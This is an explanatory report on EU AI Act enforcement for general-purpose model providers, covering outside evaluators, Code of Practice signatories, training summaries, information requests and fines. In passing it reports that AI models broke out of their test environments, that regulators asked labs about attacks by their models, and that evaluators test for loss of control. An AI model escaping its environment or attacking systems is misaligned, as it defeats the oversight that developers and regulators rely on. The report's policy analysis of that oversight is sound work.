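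| | Evaluators under the Code | Embedded evaluators | Evaluation under Article 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The company | The company | The Commission |
| What they examine | The systemic risks of one model | Also training, internal use and safety practices | One model, for compliance or systemic risk |
| Access | Can include model internals and the version with the fewest safeguards | Employee-level at Anthropic; more limited at OpenAI | Can include everything employees have |
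| Publication | After release, the company can normally delay it by up to 30 business days | Negotiated with each evaluator | Experts must protect confidential information |
| Legal force | A voluntary way to show compliance with Article 55 | A voluntary promise | An obligation, with fines for refusal |

The pledges go further than the Code in letting outsiders see how a company makes decisions. An evaluator who can talk to engineers may learn that a worrying result never reached the person who approved the release, which no test of the finished model would reveal. But using embedded evaluators does not automatically meet the requirements of Appendix 3.5. For example, Apollo's work at OpenAI is relevant to loss of control but would not replace an outside test for biological weapons or manipulation.

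It is also unclear how freely staff can speak to these evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. The Code forbids retaliation against evaluators, and its example on whistleblowing covers people who give information to the authorities. An employee who speaks to a private evaluator is not clearly in either group, so the company should state in writing what staff may tell evaluators.

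### Security, trade secrets and the shortage of evaluators

Companies object that deep access makes theft easier. An attacker could bribe or hack any additional person who can reach a model's weights. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry submission on the Code, complained that giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access, time, computing power and engineering support went far beyond existing practice. It preferred methods such as bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting faults.

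The final Code requires "adequate" access instead, and lets companies take security into account. Evaluators can work on the company's premises or on hardware it supplies, so they do not need to take away a copy of the weights. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, argue for tests that examine a model's internals and describe technical safeguards for conducting them remotely. Bug bounties are a poor substitute because participants usually see only the public version of a model and look for whatever interests them, so the most important risk may never be tested.

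The dispute over trade secrets is harder to settle because the details of a training method may be valuable to competitors and also needed to judge a risk. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Amodei had said the previous month that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

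Anthropic replied that the evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek the right to approve the full text. Under Apollo's agreement, for example, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

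Under the Code, a company's right to approve an outside evaluator's reports would need careful limits. The company can check a draft for trade secrets without controlling the evaluator's conclusions, but if it can reject the whole report for any reason, the evaluator is hardly independent. Confidentiality is also a much weaker reason for withholding findings from the AI Office than from the public. The Code lets existing confidentiality obligations limit which outside reports a company attaches to its Model Report, but the company must still include all test results relevant to understanding the risks.

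Qualified evaluators are also scarce. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool as even smaller than the AI Office's own small team for models with systemic risk. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Commission may want the same kind of people for its evaluations. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but make the shortage worse.

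Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that a small team can do the job. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, arguing that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Uuk suggests that the Commission fund independent evaluators, train new ones and keep a public register of those who have worked with the AI Office. These measures would take years to produce many experienced evaluators. Until then, the Code's exception for a failed search is reasonable, but the AI Office should check that a company did not make the job so unattractive that nobody would take it.

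Tests would still be imperfect even with better access and more evaluators. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside a test's specific settings. A good result from an independent evaluator therefore supports a company's case for release but does not prove the model is safe.

### What to have ready before an evaluator arrives

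The search has to start months before release. The invented company from the earlier timeline plans to release its model on 1 June 2027. If it wants two weeks to act on the findings, it should run a test of 20 business days from 21 April to 18 May. If it also allows four weeks for contracts and security checks and 20 business days for a public call, it should open the call by 24 February, two days after it confirms its Framework.

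By the time the evaluator arrives, the company should have:

- a dated record of the search, with the selection criteria and the reasons for choosing this evaluator
- a contract that covers fees, other business between the two parties, redactions and publication, and leaves the conclusions to the evaluator
- the version it plans to release and the version with the fewest safeguards, both running in a secure workspace
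- the system prompt, relevant training information and previous test results, including bad ones
- reserved computing time and an engineer who can fix technical problems
- a named executive who receives the findings and can delay the release

Much of this would also be useful in an evaluation under Article 92, but the Commission sets the deadline and may ask for more. The law firm CMS concluded from the draft rules that providers should engage early and have their procedures ready. For example, a company should decide in advance who has the legal authority to grant access and who would prepare an objection to an expert with a conflict of interest.

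A company relies on its logs to notice when somebody copies its model weights. The Commission can have a company switch off logging only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of its evaluation require. A company that keeps its security alerts separate from its records of prompts and answers can stop recording the Commission's tests and still detect a theft.

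## Meta and xAI: complying without signing the whole Code

The Code that sets the rules on risk officers, Model Reports and outside evaluators is voluntary. Meta, which develops the Llama models, has not signed any of its three chapters. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has signed only the safety and security chapter. Both have the same duties under the AI Act as OpenAI or Google but must prove compliance differently.

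### Who has signed

As of 9 September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 signatories of the whole Code. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. The page noted separately that xAI had signed only one chapter. Meta was not on the list, so neither company's position had changed since the summer of 2025.

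The list of signatories has become shorter. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. One small company, Accexible, was still on the European Commission's list in April 2026 but was gone by September. Companies may withdraw at any time, but the list doesn't give reasons. All the large developers that Euronews named were still listed.

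In July 2026, Meta did sign a different code, on the transparency of AI-generated content. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026) links the decision to Meta's existing work on identifying and labelling AI-generated images and video. The transparency code does not help Meta show that it meets its duties as a model provider.

No major Chinese developer has signed the general-purpose Code. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as non-signatories in early 2026, and none of them was on the September list. The Act still applies to them if they offer models in the EU, for example as a download. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission sent requests for information to Chinese companies, among others, in late August.

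### Why Meta and xAI held back

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, according to the law firm UGGC Avocats. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He also warned that it would slow the development of advanced models in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build on them.

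xAI's objection was narrower. It accepted that part of the Code promotes safety, but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", as The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported.

The complaint about scope has some merit on copyright. Signatories to the Code commit to reducing the risk that their models produce infringing content and to setting up a contact point for complaints, and Article 53 mentions neither. However, a copyright policy that didn't cover model output would leave out an obvious way to infringe copyright.

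Meta's argument about legal uncertainty is less convincing, because refusing to sign leaves a company with less certainty. The Commission and the AI Board have accepted the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but nobody has approved Meta's alternative in advance.

The Commission published its guidelines for model providers on the day Meta refused to sign. They let a provider decline, but it must then explain its own method of complying and may face more questions. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The prospect of extra scrutiny does put pressure on companies, but the Commission also has a practical reason for it, because it initially knows less about how a non-signatory works.

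### Technical documentation and copyright

The first duty under Article 53 is to keep technical documentation, and Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is meant to perform, its release date, its licence and the rules for acceptable use
- its architecture, number of parameters, inputs and outputs
- the training method, the main design choices and the reasons for them
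- where the training data came from and how the company selected and cleaned it
- the computing power used for training, and the known or estimated energy consumption

For a model with systemic risk, the provider also includes in the file its evaluation methods and results, and details of any adversarial testing. The public may never see this file, which is separate from the information for companies that build on the model.

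The Code's transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form for this work. Anyone can download the form, so xAI could use it without signing the chapter. The company would still have to explain to the AI Office how its documentation meets the Act, but a familiar format would make that easier.

The second duty is to have a copyright policy. EU law generally allows companies to copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. But rightholders can reserve their works from commercial mining. A newspaper can do this with a robots.txt file, which lists the pages crawlers may not collect. A provider's policy must cover how it finds and respects such reservations.

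Recital 106 of the Act applies this duty to any provider that offers a model in the EU, wherever the training took place. This matters to Meta and xAI because they could otherwise argue that training in the United States falls outside EU copyright rules. They may still make that argument, because a recital is not binding by itself.

The rules are more lenient for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers need not retrain these models or make them "unlearn" data if this is impossible for past training, if information about the data is missing, or if recovering that information would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify any such case in their copyright policy and training summary.

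### The public summary of training content

Every provider must also publish a summary of the content it used for training. The Commission released the template for this summary on 24 July 2025, as the law firm Paul, Weiss noted. Signing the Code does not exempt a provider from this requirement, so OpenAI and Meta must both publish a summary.

The template has three parts. The first identifies the provider and the model, and gives the types of data, their approximate amount and the date of the latest data. The second lists the sources: public datasets, licensed and other private data, material collected from websites, users' data, and synthetic data generated by other AI models. The third describes how the provider respected copyright reservations and removed illegal content.

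For websites, the provider lists the top 10 percent of domain names by the amount of content it collected from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large company that collected text from two million domains would name 200,000 of them. A local newspaper among the other 1.8 million could not learn from the summary that its articles were in the training data. A photographer might find her agency's website on the list but could not tell whether the company had used her pictures.

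This compromise protects trade secrets but leaves rightholders with less information. A full list of works would be enormous and would show competitors much of how a company builds its datasets. With only a summary, a rightholder may find reason to ask questions but can rarely learn whether the company used a particular work.

The Swiss model Apertus shows how much a developer can choose to disclose. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025, with a public summary for the EU. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) from public sources and name the datasets. They also removed text from older collections of web pages if the site it came from had since blocked AI crawlers.

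Apertus is an easy case because its developers planned from the start to publish their data sources. Meta has more to explain because it announced in 2025 that it would train its AI on public posts by adults in the EU, and the template has a section for users' data. A provider that has licensing agreements with rightholders has to disclose that they exist, but not what it paid.

### The authorised representative

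Article 54 requires Meta and xAI to appoint an EU representative. The same duty applies to American signatories such as OpenAI, because the Code does not cover it. The representative can be a specialist firm or one of the provider's own European subsidiaries.

The representative keeps the technical documentation and the provider's contact details for ten years. It also needs a written mandate to check that the provider has met its duties under Article 53 and, where relevant, Article 55. The mandate must also let it answer reasoned requests from the AI Office and cooperate with the authorities on any action they take about the model.

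The authorities can contact the representative as well as, or instead of, the provider. The representative therefore needs the documents and someone at the provider who will answer its questions, not just a postal address in Dublin.

The representative must end the mandate if it "considers or has reason to consider" that the provider is breaching the Act, and must immediately tell the AI Office why. For example, it must do both if it discovers that the provider has no copyright policy and refuses to write one. Because "has reason to consider" is enough to trigger these duties, a representative also takes a risk if it ignores warning signs in the documents.

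This rule could give the AI Office an early warning, but its value depends on who holds the mandate. A subsidiary is unlikely to report its parent company. An outside firm is freer to do so, though it may lack the expertise to judge whether a test for biological weapons risks was adequate.

### What open-source developers still owe

Open-source developers can be exempt from the documentation duties and from having to appoint a representative, unless their model has systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of their training data, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about the data used to train it.

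The European Commission reads the conditions for this exemption strictly. The licence must not require payment, and the developer's public information must explain the model's inputs and outputs, its abilities and limits, and how to build it into a product.

| What the developer does | Can it use the exemption? |
|---|---|
| Requires users to credit it | Yes |
| Restricts dangerous uses in a proportionate and non-discriminatory way | Yes |
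| Sells optional support or extra tools | Yes |
| Allows only research or non-commercial use | No |
| Requires a separate licence above a certain number of users | No |
| Offers the model only on its own website, with paid access or advertisements | No |
| Collects personal data in return for access | No, unless it uses the data only for security and without commercial gain |

Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, would fail this test, although Meta has often called its Llama models open source. The licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence. Meta trained the model with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which puts it above the threshold for systemic risk. Because the model was released before August 2025, Meta has until August 2027 to comply.

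DeepSeek's R1 has a better claim to the open-source exemption. DeepSeek released it in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. For R1's base model, that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the systemic-risk threshold. If the Commission does not designate R1 as a model with systemic risk, DeepSeek may not need a representative for it. It would still need a copyright policy and a training summary by August 2027.

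### What a non-signatory must show instead

A provider outside the Code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the provider's measures with those in the Code, which makes the Code a reference point even for companies that rejected it.

The comparison would show a governance gap at Meta, because the director who assesses risks works under the Chief AI Officer, who approves releases. Meta would need to explain who can challenge the Chief AI Officer and support its answer with evidence, such as records of past disagreements. It does not have to appoint the independent risk executive and auditor described in the Code.

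xAI faces the same exercise on transparency and copyright. If it has no contact point for copyright complaints, for example, it could show that rightholders reach the right person through its ordinary legal department and get a reply. Simply calling the Code's measure excessive would not explain how xAI meets its own duty.

| | Signed the whole Code, such as OpenAI | Signed the safety chapter, xAI | Signed nothing, Meta |
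|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation and copyright | Can rely on the Code | Must justify its own method | Must justify its own method |
| Systemic risk | Can rely on the Code | Can rely on the Code | Must justify its own method |
| Training summary | Must publish it | Must publish it | Must publish it |
| EU representative | Needs one if based outside the EU | Needs one | Needs one |
| Main subject of supervision | Whether it follows the Code | The Code for safety, its own method for the rest | Its own method for everything |

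Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models throughout each model's life. The Commission expects to need more detail from them, including on changes to a model after release. Answering these requests could therefore take up the time a company saves on legal work by not signing.

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from these requests that the Office expects companies to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. His firm acts as a representative for model providers, so he has seen the process from inside but also profits when companies take these duties seriously. He slightly overstates the requirement, because a non-signatory has to comply with the Act rather than the Code's chapters. The difference may be small in practice if the Office compares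 every alternative with the Code.

### What a signature is worth

When supervising signatories, the Commission concentrates on whether they follow the Code. It may also count their commitments in their favour when it sets fines. Signatories discuss how to apply the Code consistently in a joint taskforce chaired by the AI Office.

A signatory that breaks the law can still be fined. The maximum is the same as for a non-signatory, and any reduction depends on the circumstances. Christoph estimates that 3 percent of worldwide turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, so the fine could be very large even after a generous reduction. Signing also gives the AI Office more specific promises to check. If xAI missed a deadline for a Model Report, the Office could point to the exact measure in the chapter xAI signed, whereas with Meta it would have to argue from the shorter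 text of Article 55.

A signature is also poor evidence of good safety work. Based on public documents, the Future of Life Institute graded Meta above both xAI and Mistral on safety frameworks, although Mistral signed the whole Code. The AI Office therefore has a reason not to relax its checks just because a company has signed.

Before enforcement began, Christoph argued that visibly heavier scrutiny of non-signatories would give companies such as Meta a reason to sign the Code. The early evidence does not show that the Office has scrutinized non-signatories more heavily. Mondaq reports that more than 30 of the companies that received the Office's first requests had published no detailed training summary and had not taken part in informal talks, but a signatory could also have failed to do these things.

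Meta may therefore lose little by refusing to sign if it publishes its summaries and answers the Office's questions well. For a small developer with no legal department, signing is probably easier. The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign each new version, so Meta and xAI would have chances to reconsider.

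## The first formal requests for information, August 2026

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it received them. It sent formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose AI models, with questions about security, outside testing and copyright. The Commission says more than 30 companies received one. On 11 October, Arab 48 reported that the Commission was reviewing the replies. A request does not mean a company has broken the law, but a company that ignores one risks a fine.

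### What the Office asked, and whom

Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) gives the most detail on the security questions. It draws on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, security and democracy. The Office wanted to know:

- how the provider protects its model and the physical infrastructure behind it
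- how it would stop a person, or another AI system, from stealing the model
- what access it gives outside evaluators
- what it did about their safety recommendations
- how it monitors the use of the model after release

A company can answer most of these questions by describing its policies. The question about recommendations is harder, because only the company's records can show whether anyone acted on an evaluator's advice.

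According to Mondaq, the Office sent the copyright questions to companies that had neither published a training summary nor joined informal talks with it. It asked how they comply with EU copyright rules and told them to provide the summary. The Office had already tried persuasion, and in March an official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming, while larger ones hesitated to share information, including the summary (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

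The Commission did not name the recipients in August, but a spokesman said they were in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The news site Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received a request, and none had replied by publication. Virkkunen said the Office had not written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some. A company that received no request may therefore have been more open with the Office than one that did. In October, the Commission named OpenAI and Anthropic when it asked them about attacks by their models (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

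Several news reports present the August requests as a response to the summer's incidents, in which AI models broke out of their test environments. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) calls those incidents the trigger. The incidents may well explain the questions about security, but not those about training summaries. Mätzler also describes a much broader check of whether companies had classified their models, drafted their documents and appointed a representative. The Office would probably have sent requests of this kind in its first weeks anyway.

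### The date and the number of recipients

Published accounts differ on when the Office issued the requests. Mätzler gives 24 August, Borak's report of the Commission's announcement appeared on 26 August, and Mondaq gives 29 August. Mondaq's date cannot be right, because the spokesman confirmed on 26 August that the requests had gone out. The 29th was a Saturday, and Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, which may explain the error. Mätzler's date is the most reliable, since his firm deals with such requests for its clients.

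Sources also disagree about what the number covers. Mondaq and Nemko Digital apply "more than 30" only to the copyright requests, which would make the total higher. In its statement of 1 September, the Commission uses the figure for all the companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, applies it to all the requests and adds that they mostly concerned safety and copyright. Borak's spokesman had used the same total.

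Both counts could be right if most companies received the same basic questions. Mätzler says providers of models with systemic risk received "additional questions" on Article 55. More than 30 companies would then have had to answer questions about copyright, and a smaller group of them would also have had to answer questions about security.

### Whether a company can ignore a "simple request"

The Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". That title could mislead a lawyer who knows EU competition law, where a company may decline to answer a simple request but must answer one the Commission makes by formal decision.

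The AI Act uses the same distinction for AI systems. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, which the Omnibus added, the AI Office can request information about the systems it supervises by simple request or by decision. In a simple request, the Office must tell the company that it need not reply, but that any reply must be correct and not misleading. If the Office uses a decision, the company must answer and can ask the Court of Justice to review the decision.

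Requests about models are made under a different provision, Article 91, which does not make this distinction. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the provider or its representative "shall supply the information requested". Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. A model provider should therefore treat the August letters as compulsory, whatever their title.

| | Simple request about an AI system | Decision about an AI system | Request about a model |
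|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 75a | Article 75a | Article 91 |
| Must the company answer? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine for a misleading answer | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Maximum fine for no answer | None | €15 million or 3% of turnover, with possible daily payments | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

A company that did not answer could argue only that it had made an honest mistake, because Article 91 requires the letter to warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but not of fines for failing to reply. Together with the title, this omission might persuade the Commission to impose a lower fine, but it would be reckless to rely on that in advance.

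The difference matters most to companies such as OpenAI, which the Office supervises both for its models and for ChatGPT. Such a company should first check the legal basis of any request it receives, because answering the same question could be voluntary for a product like ChatGPT but compulsory for the model behind it.

A request under Article 91 must also state its purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. The Commission may ask only for the documentation under Articles 53 and 55 and for additional information it needs to assess compliance. A provider that thinks a question goes beyond these limits can object in writing. But Article 91 does not mention a right to have the Court review the request, so the provider may have to wait until it is fined and contest the fine.

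### The steps from informal talks to a fine

Supervision normally starts with informal technical compliance dialogues, and the European Commission uses its formal powers only when these dialogues are not enough. The Act does not penalise companies for staying out of the dialogues, but the August requests suggest that those that do are more likely to receive formal questions.

The Act also lets the AI Office hold a structured dialogue with a provider before it requests information, access to a model or a measure. The provider has no right to insist on one.

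| Step | What the Commission can do | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | Discuss the provider's methods informally | No specific article |
| Request for information | Demand documents and answers | Article 91 |
| Evaluation | Test the model itself | Article 92 |
| Structured dialogue | Discuss a problem before using a formal power | Articles 91, 92 and 93 |
| Binding commitments | Make a provider's promises legally binding | Article 93(3) |
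| Measures | Request corrections, safeguards or withdrawal of the model | Article 93 |
| Fine | Punish a breach or a failure to cooperate | Article 101 |

The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. If a reply showed that a provider had no copyright policy, for example, the Commission could start proceedings for a fine without first requesting a measure.

The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of measure. The Commission can request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, for instance by publishing a missing training summary. It can request safeguards against a systemic risk if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can request that the provider restrict access to the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. These requests are effectively binding because Article 101 allows fines for refusal.

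The first kind of measure does not cover the systemic-risk duties in Article 55, so if a reply to the August questions revealed weak protection against theft, the Commission could not use that provision to request better security. It would have to evaluate the model first, start proceedings for a fine or persuade the provider to act voluntarily. Article 93 attaches fewer written conditions to withdrawing a model than to adding safeguards. Withdrawal only has to be "necessary and appropriate", though a court would probably demand strong reasons for such a drastic step.

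A provider can settle by offering commitments to reduce a systemic risk during a structured dialogue. The Commission can then make those commitments binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to the commitments procedure in EU competition law, which ends a case without a finding that the company broke the law. The option exists only for systemic risks, so a provider without a training summary cannot use it to settle that breach.

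Suppose the Commission's tests show that a model helps users attack hospital networks. The provider might offer to limit its cyber functions to vetted customers and report on misuse every month. If the Commission accepts, it avoids a long legal dispute and the provider keeps the model on the market. If the provider breaks the commitment, the Commission can reopen the case.

### Urgent measures and the right of defence

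The European Commission adopted the procedure for fines on 20 July 2026, in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. The regulation protects providers in several ways, but it also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, which Articles 93 and 101 do not mention. In urgent cases, the Commission can order these measures before it opens proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence appears sufficient before a full investigation. There must also be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

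This power could matter if a provider were about to release a dangerous model, because ordinary proceedings would take too long. A provider might argue that the Commission cannot give itself such a power in an implementing regulation, which is meant to set out the details of a law. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model. Only the Court of Justice can settle this.

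The Commission can request information and evaluate a model before it opens proceedings, but a case that leads to a fine starts with the decision to open them. It then sends the provider preliminary findings explaining what it thinks the provider did wrong. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes used only as evidence. The page limit is fairly generous, but three weeks is very little time to answer a technical case about a large model.

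A provider can ask for more time before a deadline expires, including the deadline for an information request, if it gives good reasons. The Commission considers whether an extension would harm the investigation, so a company that needs translations or data from an old training run should explain this at once.

After it receives the preliminary findings, the provider also gets every document they mention, with business secrets removed. A small number of its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see most of the file without redactions, but they may not share what they read with the provider. The provider's own engineers might therefore be unable to check a test result that contains another firm's secrets, and would have to rely on an outside expert, of whom there are few. Neither the provider nor its outside advisers can see the internal documents of the Commission or the Scientific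 Panel.

The 21-day rule covers only proceedings for fines. For other measures, where the Act provides no procedural rights, model providers have those in the EU's general law on product inspections, according to a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91*. Under that law, an authority must give reasons for a measure and normally allow the company at least ten working days to comment. It can shorten or omit that period in urgent cases.

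The Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. Every request for information restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. A company that hears nothing for two years after answering a request could still be fined, so it should keep the records behind its answer.

### The maximum fine

A fine can reach 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. The same ceiling applies whether it breached its duties, gave a false or incomplete answer, ignored a request, refused access to a model or failed to carry out a measure.

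Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that do not answer a request or that deny access for an evaluation. That figure is not in Article 101 and appears to come from Article 99(5), which covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify products. *Article 75c*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, extends the same maximum to wrong answers given to the AI Office, but only about the AI systems the Office supervises.

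Two invented companies show how much this matters.

| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide turnover | €120 million | €40 billion |
| 3% of turnover | €3.6 million | €1.2 billion |
| Maximum fine under Article 101 | €15 million | €1.2 billion |
| Maximum under the lower ceiling | €7.5 million | €400 million |

The two parts of the ceiling are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the ceiling is the fixed €15 million, which is 12.5 percent of the small developer's turnover. Article 101 sets no lower maximum for small companies, although the Commission must keep any fine proportionate.

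Freshfields' *Understanding fines under the AI Act* interprets turnover as the turnover of the whole corporate group. On that reading, if the large developer owned the small one, the maximum fine for a breach by the small one would be at least €1.2 billion. Article 101 refers only to the turnover of providers, so a group could contest this interpretation, but planning for the higher figure would be sensible.

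These are maximums. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the provider made under the Code or Article 93. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 101 also refers to "periodic penalty payments", which accumulate until a company complies, but it does not give the Commission a clear power to impose them on model providers. Article 75c expressly gives it that power for AI systems, so the omission is likely to help a model provider that challenges such a payment.

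### How a company would answer

The Commission is using established methods in its new investigations of model providers. Orrick (2024) draws lessons from competition cases on how companies can reduce their risk. Mondaq suggests adapting the procedures that many firms already have for data protection inspections.

A company that receives a request with the security and copyright questions from August should first make one executive accountable for the whole reply. Otherwise the security team, the researchers and the lawyers may each answer their own questions accurately but contradict one another. The executive needs authority to demand documents from every department, so the vice president responsible for the Safety and Security Framework or the general counsel would be suitable. The head of research would be a poor choice because many answers would describe her own decisions. The people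 with legal authority to represent the company must approve the reply. Outside lawyers may submit it, but the company remains fully responsible for any error.

The team then prepares an index that links each question to the evidence and to what the company has already said in public.

| Subject of the question | Evidence to collect | Published claim to check |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Register of devices that store the weights, access reviews, audit reports | Safety framework |
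| Outside evaluators | Contracts, and logs of the access they had | System card |
| Their recommendations | A list with the decision, date and person responsible for each | System card and framework |
| Monitoring after release | Records of misuse and what the company did about it | Usage policy |
| Copyright | Crawler settings, and records of how it respected reservations | Copyright policy |
| Training data | List of datasets and their sources | Training summary |

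The check against published claims is the step most likely to prevent a serious mistake. For example, the company's public framework might state that it reviews access to the model's weights every six months when, according to its log, the last review was ten months ago. Replying "Our policy requires a review every six months" would be true but would mislead the Office about the company's practice. The company should give the real date, say when it will carry out the overdue review, and correct its public statement. It should also compare the reply with its Model Report and anything it has filed in California, because a regulator can easily notice different accounts of the same safeguard.

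Legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers, is narrower in EU competition cases than many American companies expect. The Court of Justice protects communications with independent lawyers qualified in the EU that relate to a company's defence. It does not protect communications with in-house lawyers, and it has not extended protection to lawyers qualified only in the United States. No court has yet decided how privilege works in a case about an AI model. Until one does, a company should get sensitive advice about a request from an independent EU lawyer and keep it separate from ordinary technical documents, such as test reports, which do not become privileged just because someone sends them to a lawyer.

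A company generally cannot refuse to give the AI Office a document just because it contains a trade secret, but it can mark the secret parts and explain why they are confidential. If the Commission later opens proceedings, it can require a justification for each document and a version without the secrets. If the company does not provide them, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. Preparing both versions at the start is much easier than searching through hundreds of files a year later.

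Model providers submit documents about their obligations to the European Commission through EU SEND, a secure online platform. The implementing regulation requires a qualified electronic signature, the most secure form of digital signature under EU law. The Commission treats a digital document as received on the day it sends an acknowledgement, but if the file will not open, it does not treat the document as received. Providers should therefore test the signature and file formats early and reply a few days before the deadline.

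### Complaints and whistleblowers

The Office can also get information through complaints. Any person or organisation can use the European Commission's Complaint Tool to report concerns about AI systems that the Office supervises. A downstream provider can complain about the model itself if it believes the model's provider has breached Articles 53 to 55. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) calls for a signed form in any official EU language. The complainant must explain why it counts as a downstream provider and give enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach.

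These complaints are confidential but not anonymous, so a small company might hesitate to report the supplier of the model its only product runs on. Under the implementing regulation, anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission documents for proceedings also agrees that the accused provider may get access to them, subject to the rules on confidential information. A complainant should therefore mark its business secrets from the start. It can also give its opinion before the Commission closes proceedings that started with its complaint.

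The Whistleblower Tool lets people with a professional connection to a provider, or to an organisation that uses an AI system, anonymously report violations that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust. An engineer could use it to report that her company had falsely told the Office that it carried out an access review.

Authors and newspapers have no equivalent route for complaints about a model, because they are not downstream providers and the Complaint Tool covers systems rather than models. They can still write to the AI Office or sue under copyright law. But their formal position is weak even though they have the strongest interest in training summaries, so the Office has good reason to pursue missing summaries on its own initiative, as it did in August.

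### Whether the Office has enough people

In June 2026, the AI Office had about 140 staff, about 40 of whom worked on AI safety. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Many of the 140 do other work, such as supporting research and industry. The 40 safety staff are closer to the group that Pour Demain had in mind, although they may not include everyone who checks copyright policies. On that comparison, the number of supervisory staff would need to grow roughly fourfold to meet the recommendation.

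If between 5 and 15 companies provide models with systemic risk, as the experts who drafted the Code assumed, the Office now has between three and eight safety specialists for each. That is enough to read a Model Report carefully and hold regular talks, but probably too few to evaluate several models, examine an incident and prepare a fine against a company with a large legal team all at the same time. The Omnibus has also given the Office more AI systems to supervise.

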